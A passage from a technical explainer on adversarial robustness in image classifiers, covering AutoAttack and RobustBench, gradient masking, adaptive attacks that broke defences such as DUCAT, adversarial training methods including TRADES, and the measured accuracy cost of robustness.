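| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | Gradients that vanish because the scores are large |
| Targeted FAB | A search for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | Some kinds of gradient masking |
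| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries | Gradients that are missing or misleading |

APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with the scaling problem. In its basic form, it is

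DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the true class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, with the first class correct, the loss is −1.0/1.5, or about −0.67. Multiplying every score by 200 leaves it unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four, so neither works as written on a two-class diagnosis. *Busting the Paper Ballot* uses a modified version of the loss to overcome the zero gradients in its ballot classifiers.

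The attack's loss function greatly affected the measured robustness of one CIFAR-10 model, which had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. APGD-CE left its accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 0%. The model's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same answer when they are given the same image. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

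### The entry rules of RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Its organisers run AutoAttack themselves and also list any lower figure that another attack has achieved. To qualify, a defence must have a public paper, and its designers must share the trained weights with the organisers. Without the weights, an entry can appear only temporarily, marked as unverified. The model itself must meet three conditions:

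- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These conditions exclude the main sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard but prefer reliable figures to a list open to every defence.

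A model can satisfy the conditions and still cause AutoAttack to overestimate its robustness. In the k-Winners-Take-All defence, each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is unreliable for finding attacks. The designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, mostly because of Square Attack, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

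### Warning signs

If a limited-access attack lowers accuracy more than a full-access one, the full-access test is probably faulty, since an attacker with full access could also run the limited-access attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives the example of a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Its accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under full-access PGD, but 48.76% under limited-access PGD. An adaptive attack using a form of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

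Robust accuracy should also fall sharply at a very large budget. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the model must give them all the same label. That label is correct for only 10% of images if there are ten equally common classes. With no limit at all, the attacker can replace each image with one from another class, and accuracy should reach zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing to find changes that exist.

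Athalye and colleagues list three more signs of masking:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Researchers now often check for these signs and report their absence as evidence of real robustness. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tested PGD with 1 to 200 steps and budgets from 2/255 to 64/255, and found that accuracy fell as the attack became stronger. This is useful evidence, but some defences with masked gradients show none of the five signs, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly warns that a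 completely ineffective defence could satisfy its own, longer checklist.

### Defences that seem to cost no accuracy

Faulty tests can make the robustness-accuracy trade-off look smaller than it is. An undefended model has high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. If a defence only masks the gradients, the model keeps most of its clean accuracy and also looks robust when tested with a weak attack.

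Croce and Hein's results fit this explanation. They retested 25 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For the six models with a clean accuracy above 90%, robust accuracy was 15 to 40 points lower than reported. Sixteen of the other 19 lost less than 6 points. The model with the highest reported robust accuracy, 68.7%, had a clean accuracy of 90.25%, so it seemed to be both robust and accurate. On retesting, its robust accuracy was 36.45%, lower than the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which had a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

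A more recent defence, DUCAT, passed AutoAttack before a new attack broke it. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary adversarial training loses accuracy because it forces the model to put clean and altered images in the same class. DUCAT gives each class a "dummy" partner to take altered images. A CIFAR-10 model then has 20 outputs, and if the highest score is for "dummy cat", the software reports "cat". The paper claims that this improved both clean and robust accuracy.

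*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why AutoAttack overestimates this defence. AutoAttack's attacks try to push the "cat" score below some other score, and the easiest score to raise is "dummy cat", which the software converts back to "cat". DAWA lowers both scores at once, concentrating on whichever is higher, until a different animal or object scores highest. The table gives results for DUCAT combined with three forms of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

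| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT + DUCAT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency-AT + DUCAT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| MART + DUCAT | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |

Under AutoAttack, the two models with the highest clean accuracy also seemed the most robust. Under DAWA, the model with the lowest clean accuracy was the most robust, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness reappeared. Like AutoAttack's figures, DAWA's are only upper limits on robustness.

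DUCAT's designers argue that converting "dummy cat" to "cat" outside the network puts attackers at a disadvantage. That might hinder an attacker who doesn't know about the conversion, but one with full access does, and DAWA includes the conversion in its definition of success. DUCAT also appears to meet all three of RobustBench's conditions for models, so those conditions don't guarantee that AutoAttack's result is accurate.

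### What AutoAttack does not cover

RobustBench uses AutoAttack only for small L∞ and L2 changes. For L0 changes, which alter a few pixels by any amount, researchers use a separate set of attacks called sAA. sAA also misses some adversarial examples. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared it with a new attack on several CIFAR-10 models. The new attack succeeded on 455 images where sAA failed, and sAA succeeded on 263 where the new attack failed.

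A good result at 8/255 also doesn't show that a model resists patches, whose pixels can take any colour, or smooth changes that spread over the whole image but exceed the usual budgets. In *TARO* (2026), an attack using such smooth changes reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% for two defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Randomized defences need a modified test, because an altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. To test such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, but this isn't always enough. The designers of DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a later test that controlled the randomness found 16.8%.

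AutoAttack also isn't designed to evade detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. It searches only for images that the classifier mislabels, so a detector might reject every image it produces and still miss an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods with adaptive attacks.

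## Adversarial training and its measured cost in accuracy

Adversarial training remained effective in the retests that broke most other defences, and nearly every model on RobustBench uses some form of it. How much it lowers clean accuracy depends on the dataset, the perturbation budget, the training method and the undefended model chosen for comparison.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

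min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the most damaging change. If training brought this worst-case loss close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the model on the training images, whatever method the attacker used. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD and the guarantee is lost.

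The training loop goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
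5. Discard the altered images and continue with the next batch.

When the same image appears again in training, the program computes a new alteration, because the weights have changed and the old one may no longer fool the network.

Step 4 might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the weights change in response to one particular δ, and another δ might then become the worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimization theory, shows that the step goes in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, since they contain components whose slope changes abruptly and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

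The task is also harder than ordinary classification. Two groups of points that a straight line can separate may need a much more complicated boundary once each point becomes a small square that has to stay on one side. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need more capacity for this. Some small networks that could learn to classify well from unaltered images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

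### The first measurements

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' large network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On 10,000 test images, that means about 1,270 errors instead of 480. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a full-access attack with 20 steps of PGD.

The defended network did much better against attackers with less access. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD images made on a separately trained copy of itself and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, on images made on an undefended copy. A user concerned only about attacks transferred from undefended models therefore gets far more protection with the same 7.9-point loss of clean accuracy.

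On MNIST, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less, from 99.2% to 98.8%. The defended network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### TRADES

Robust accuracy can be low for two reasons, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate with a simple identity:

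robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across a nearby class boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 12.7% and got 54.2% of images wrong under attack, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. For an image x with label y, it minimises

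L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is a penalty for changing the prediction when the image changes, and the weight 1/λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat", and the worst alteration lowers this to 40%, with "dog" as the only other class. Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only the altered image, so the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. TRADES adds the loss on the original image, which is −log 0.9, or 0.11, to a weighted penalty for the change in prediction. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and is 0.55 here. The total loss is 0.66 with a weight of 1 and 3.41 with a weight of 6.

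When the penalty has a high weight, training can reduce the total loss by making predictions more stable, even if they become less accurate. In the extreme case, a model that gives every image the same probabilities has a penalty of zero but is useless as a classifier.

The penalty in TRADES compares two predictions and doesn't use the label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images. The attack it uses in training has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the penalty is at its minimum at the unaltered image and its gradient there is zero.

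Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. The table shows results for six of them, tested against 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the points of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained, compared with the row above.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
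|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 2.16 |

Later gains in robustness sacrifice more clean accuracy than early ones. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.10 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.97 points. If every error does the same harm, that change reduces total harm only where more than two thirds of inputs are attacks.

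On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the task is easier.

The curve describes one method on one network, and changing either can shift it. With a larger network and a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, beating Mądry and colleagues' model on both measures (87.30% and 47.04%). At a weight of 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. An undefended network of the same design had a clean accuracy of 95.29%, so TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points at a weight of 1 and 10.4 points at a weight of 6.

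### The extra computation

Each step of PGD needs a gradient, which takes about as much work as an ordinary training step. With 7 steps of PGD and one weight update, each batch takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training, and with 10 steps it takes about eleven times. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

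The obvious way to reduce computation is to replace PGD with FGSM, which needs one gradient for the attack and one for the update. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, timed both approaches on a single graphics card. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 after 60 passes through the training data, with a budget of 8/255. They don't name the dataset for this test, but it must be CIFAR-10, because they report the same figures for ATSS in a later CIFAR-10 test.

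| Training method | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 80.22% | 45.61% | 103 |
| TRADES | 10 or so | 80.71% | 45.94% | 111 |
| ATSS | 1 | 81.78% | 44.65% | 22 |
| FGSM with a random start | 1 | 82.33% | 42.60% | 21 |
| ATAS | 1 | 83.81% | 40.98% | 23 |

The one-step methods took about a fifth of the time, close to what we would expect from the number of gradients they compute. They also had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so part of the apparent reduction in training time reflects a trade of robust accuracy for clean accuracy. ATSS, which Zhao and colleagues propose, lost about one point of robust accuracy compared with PGD and gained about one and a half points of clean accuracy.

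No undefended network was trained for comparison. A standard accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.02%, which would mean PGD training lowers accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from differences in the training recipe.

### Two ways that training goes wrong

If adversarial training with PGD runs for too long, the model can keep improving on altered training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls, which is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found it on several datasets and showed that stopping early could match the gains from most newer training methods of the time. Another failure, catastrophic overfitting, affects one-step training, which takes less compute. The model suddenly becomes very good at resisting FGSM and loses nearly all its resistance to PGD, often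 within a single pass through the data. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, this happened after 20 passes.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to the fixed size of the FGSM step. If every training attack moves an image by 8/255, the model can learn to classify images correctly at that distance but still make errors at smaller distances. In a collapsed model, they found that accuracy under FGSM was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. PGD finds the errors at these smaller distances because it takes small steps.

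Most remedies therefore vary the attack. The simplest is to add random noise to the image first, but the noise often points against the gradient and weakens the attack. Zhao and colleagues used a step of 8/255 and measured an average change of only 6/255 after the program clipped the result to the budget. ATSS takes a larger step when the noise points away from the gradient and a smaller one when they point the same way.

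A small increase in step size can remove nearly all of a model's robustness. With a standard step of 10/255, ATSS kept an accuracy of 48.53% under 10 steps of PGD. With 12/255, it kept 0.01%, while clean accuracy rose from 81.78% to 82.35%, so choosing between the two models by clean accuracy alone would favor the one with almost no robustness.

Settings that work on CIFAR-10 may also fail on other datasets. N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds strong noise, kept 43.33% accuracy under AutoAttack in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. On PathMNIST, a collection of small pathology images, Teymourian and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 1.90% and its clean accuracy at 74.86%. Their own method, SORA, which adjusts its step size to the curvature of the loss, reached 35.54% robust and 84.88% clean accuracy.

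They used the best published settings for each rival method instead of tuning it for every dataset, which favours a method designed to need no tuning. When they searched for better settings, they found either none that worked on PathMNIST or ones that did much worse on other datasets. On PathMNIST, plain FGSM training reached only 36.54% clean and 0.42% robust accuracy, so catastrophic overfitting can also lower clean accuracy.

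### The gap across 186 defended models

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new defended model with older defended models, so a reported clean accuracy of 84% doesn't show whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) tried to compare all 186 adversarially trained models then listed on RobustBench with undefended models. The defended models came from four leaderboards, each with its own dataset and perturbation budget.

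Bunzel compared the defended models with several undefended references. The highest was the best score for each dataset on Papers with Code, a website that ranked models by their published results: 99.50% for CIFAR-10, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 and 91.00% for ImageNet. He also looked for a published accuracy for an undefended network with the same architecture as each defended one. If he found one, he counted it as a direct match. Otherwise he used a related architecture as a proxy. The table gives averages for each leaderboard, with gaps in percentage points of clean accuracy.

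| Leaderboard | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gap to best undefended model | Gap with direct matches | Direct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.92 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 4.04 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 13.96 | 10 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 30 |

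The gap to the best model is the accuracy someone gives up by choosing a typical defended model over the most accurate classifier available. Part of it comes from differences in network size and training data that have nothing to do with the defence. The gap with direct matches is a closer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, it is almost the same as the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues lost in 2017.

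The smaller accuracy gap for L2 is consistent with its smaller budget, since an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 size more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. The ImageNet models are also tested under easier conditions than the CIFAR models, with a budget half as large, so the gap of 8.52 points at 4/255 is not comparable with the gap of 7.92 points at 8/255. The ImageNet gap would probably be larger at 8/255.

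Averages include old and weak models, and the best ones lose less accuracy. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard trailed the best undefended model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, 5.70 with an L2 budget, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The MeanSparse method ranked first on all four leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy |
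|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Among CIFAR-10 models defended under the L∞ budget, MixedNUTS came closest to the best undefended model's accuracy on unaltered images, scoring 4.27 points lower. It combines a defended classifier with an undefended one. The least accurate defended model scored 54.77 points lower than the best undefended model and labelled fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

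Among the direct matches, a defended model was more accurate than its undefended counterpart only on ImageNet, and by at most 0.39 points. On the other three leaderboards, every directly matched defended model was less accurate.

### How far to trust these gaps

*VanillaBench* is a preprint by a single researcher, and it contains errors. One figure caption gives the clean accuracy of every CIFAR-10 model as 64% or less, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for CIFAR-100, where the average is 66.61%. The captions give the median for the top ten undefended ImageNet models as 93.58%, which is higher than the best score in the tables. The numbers above come from the tables, which are far more consistent with each other.

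Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies. Two models had no match. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network common among the strongest defended models, is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. A larger undefended network would probably be somewhat more accurate, so on CIFAR-10 this choice may understate the accuracy lost to the defence.

Bunzel's use of proxies appears to introduce a mistake on CIFAR-100. He reports that the most robust model, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, trails its proxy by 20.21 points. That would put the proxy's accuracy at 95.34%, which is exactly the score he gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. He lists the similar WideResNet-28-10 at 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points.

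The same mistake probably affects other models that share the proxy. Bunzel's average gap for CIFAR-100 is 17.47 points with proxies included and 13.96 with direct matches only. The second figure is safer to use, but it comes from just ten models, whose gaps range from 6.90 to 21.52 points.

Direct matches have weaknesses too. Bunzel took the undefended scores from published papers and model collections, so the two models in a pair may differ in training recipe as well as in defence. For ImageNet, he often used the original weights from a popular software library instead of newer weights trained with an improved recipe. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR models used additional training data. Both differences tend to make the measured accuracy loss too small, because they give the defended model advantages that the undefended model lacks.

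The comparison with the best undefended models instead overstates the accuracy cost. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best scores stayed the same on all three datasets. The best ImageNet model was CoCa, which learned from billions of images with labels or captions, so the filter did not work as intended.

A cleaner test would train each architecture twice with the same data and recipe, once with the defence and once without. Bunzel proposes this as future work. Until someone does it on a large scale, the direct matches support an estimate that the defence typically lowers accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on ImageNet at 4/255, and by a larger but less certain amount on CIFAR-100.

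### The trend by year

The RobustBench models in this comparison were published from 2018 to 2024. The table shows their average clean accuracy for each year, next to the best accuracy published for an undefended model by then.

| Year | CIFAR-10 L∞, defended | CIFAR-10, best undefended | Gap | ImageNet, defended | ImageNet, best undefended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | 6.43 | – | 80.62% | – |
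| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | 12.38 | 62.56% | 87.54% | 24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | 14.94 | 60.25% | 90.20% | 29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | 11.11 | – | 90.20% | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | 12.00 | 72.64% | 91.00% | 18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | 6.34 | 75.88% | 91.00% | 15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | 8.08 | 77.35% | 91.00% | 13.65 |

The gap between undefended and defended models has roughly halved on both datasets since 2020, but on CIFAR-10 it was slightly larger in 2024 than in 2018. The best undefended score rose by almost six points in 2019, mostly before defended models began to improve. Some of the later narrowing occurred because that score was then so close to 100% that it had almost no room left to rise.

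The yearly averages also depend on which models researchers happened to submit. They don't show whether a change came from better training methods, larger networks or more data, and the drop in defended accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 2023 and 2024 may not reflect a real decline in the defenses.

Robust accuracy, which the table omits, rose over the same period. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 2017 was about 44% accurate under AutoAttack, while the top model in 2024 was 75.28% accurate and also had higher clean accuracy. Adjusting a single method to gain robustness, as in the TRADES experiment, still lowers clean accuracy, but the best available combination of clean and robust accuracy has improved a lot.

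### Uneven losses across classes

An 8-point fall in average accuracy may not affect all classes equally. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The network correctly labelled 93% of unaltered car images but only 65% of unaltered cat images. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 67% for cars and 17% for cats.

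Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy most for classes that were already hard to tell apart, such as cats and dogs. Xu and colleagues found no comparable disparity between classes in networks trained without it. A shortage of cat images can't explain the disparity, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class.

A user who cares mainly about one class cannot see this loss in the average. RobustBench records only a model's overall clean and robust accuracy, and *VanillaBench* therefore has the same limitation. Neither can show whether an 8-point drop in accuracy is spread evenly over ten classes or falls mostly on two or three.

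### The trade-off during fine-tuning

Developers now often take a network already trained on a large collection of images and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues examined how robustness changes during this process. They show that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise in ordinary training too. Because they applied no defence, their results don't measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

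The researchers started from a vision transformer trained on 14 million ImageNet images. They fine-tuned it with seven methods and ran 15 steps of PGD at frequent intervals, with a small perturbation budget of 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Their robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end.

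The decline was most gradual on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes had appeared in the network's earlier training. On datasets that required finer distinctions, such as 200 species of birds or many breeds of dog, robust accuracy dropped sharply while clean accuracy gained its last 10 points. Stopping early would keep some robustness but lose much of the accuracy that fine-tuning was meant to provide.

Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. A larger area means a better balance between the two. The table shows four of the seven methods.

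| Method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Only the bias terms, constants added inside each layer | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Compacter | Small modules inserted into the network | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Linear probing | Only the final classification layer | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

BitFit was clearly the best method on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues recommend Compacter for harder tasks, but its lead over BitFit on those tasks was tiny. They report Compacter's score on Caltech256 as 57.5% above the average of the seven methods, but their own table gives 24%. The 57.5% matches the scores for dog breeds, so they seem to have swapped the two datasets.

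Even the peak of 25% on Caltech256 is low for a budget of 1/255, so the choice of method matters less than it might appear from these scores. A developer can keep a little more robustness by fine-tuning carefully, but still needs a defence.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on unaltered images that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. Accuracy on these images rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the sharp decline seen under PGD. Tests on these images alone would therefore not have revealed the loss of robustness to attack.

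## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points. Researchers who call such a loss unavoidable may mean one of three things. The data might not allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, no matter how well it was trained. The training set might be too small, in which case the loss would shrink as datasets grew. Or current training methods might cause the loss, in which case better ones would remove it. The best-known papers in the dispute often address different versions of the claim, so they conflict less than their titles suggest.

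### A problem where accuracy rules out robustness

The main argument that the data can force a trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed an artificial problem with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

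Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

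An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. This moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which leaves the averaging classifier right only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can't reverse the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

The problem limits every classifier, including those that combine the two kinds of feature. An input is "mixed" if its strong feature points to one class and the mean of its weak features points to the other. Among unaltered inputs, 5% are mixed, and in those the strong feature is wrong. After the attack, 95% are mixed, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart because the altered weak features have exactly the same distribution as genuine ones from the other class.

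Let u be the share of mixed inputs on which the classifier follows the strong feature. It then gets at least (1 − p)u of the unaltered inputs wrong. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, u can be at most δ/(1 − p). Under attack, following the strong feature gives the right answer on pu of all inputs, so

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p).

The classifier could also gain accuracy under attack on inputs where every feature points to the wrong class. To do so, it would have to predict the opposite of what all the features indicate. That would reduce clean accuracy more than making the same gain on inputs where the features disagree, so the limit still holds.

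With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, δ is 0.01. The classifier can follow the strong feature on at most 20% of mixed inputs, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At a clean accuracy of 96%, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, so lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit from 19% to 95%.

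More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. But the bound depends on p being less than 1. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be right every time, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues chose 0.95 only as an example, so their result doesn't predict how much accuracy a defence must lose on photographs.

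### Whether photographs contain such features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked in real images for the equivalent of the weak features. For a two-class problem, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. In the artificial problem, the strong feature averages 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it. A weak feature's average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but not robustly useful.

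To test whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "ship".
2. Attack an undefended network with a small, targeted change until it labels the image "ship".
3. Save the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "ship".
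4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on it in the ordinary way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, the new class was random for each image. In the other, it depended on the old class, so that every dog might be labeled "ship". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

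| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from random guessing, although their training labels had no visible connection with the pictures. The small changes to the pictures must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real ships and dogs.

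The 63.3% may overstate this slightly, because an attack towards "ship" can also add a trace of ships' robust, visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found a small such effect. The 43.7% is stronger evidence because, in that version, a network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs "ship" and score close to zero, so visible features could only have lowered the result.

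In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

Some adversarial examples don't rely on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Removing a blind spot shouldn't reduce clean accuracy, since blind spots don't help the network classify anything.

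Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that networks use non-robust features, but not that accurate classification requires them. The trade-off follows only if the robust features in photographs also predict the label imperfectly, as a strong feature does when p is below 1. They also describe a similar artificial problem in which ordinary training learns a fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

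### The distance between classes

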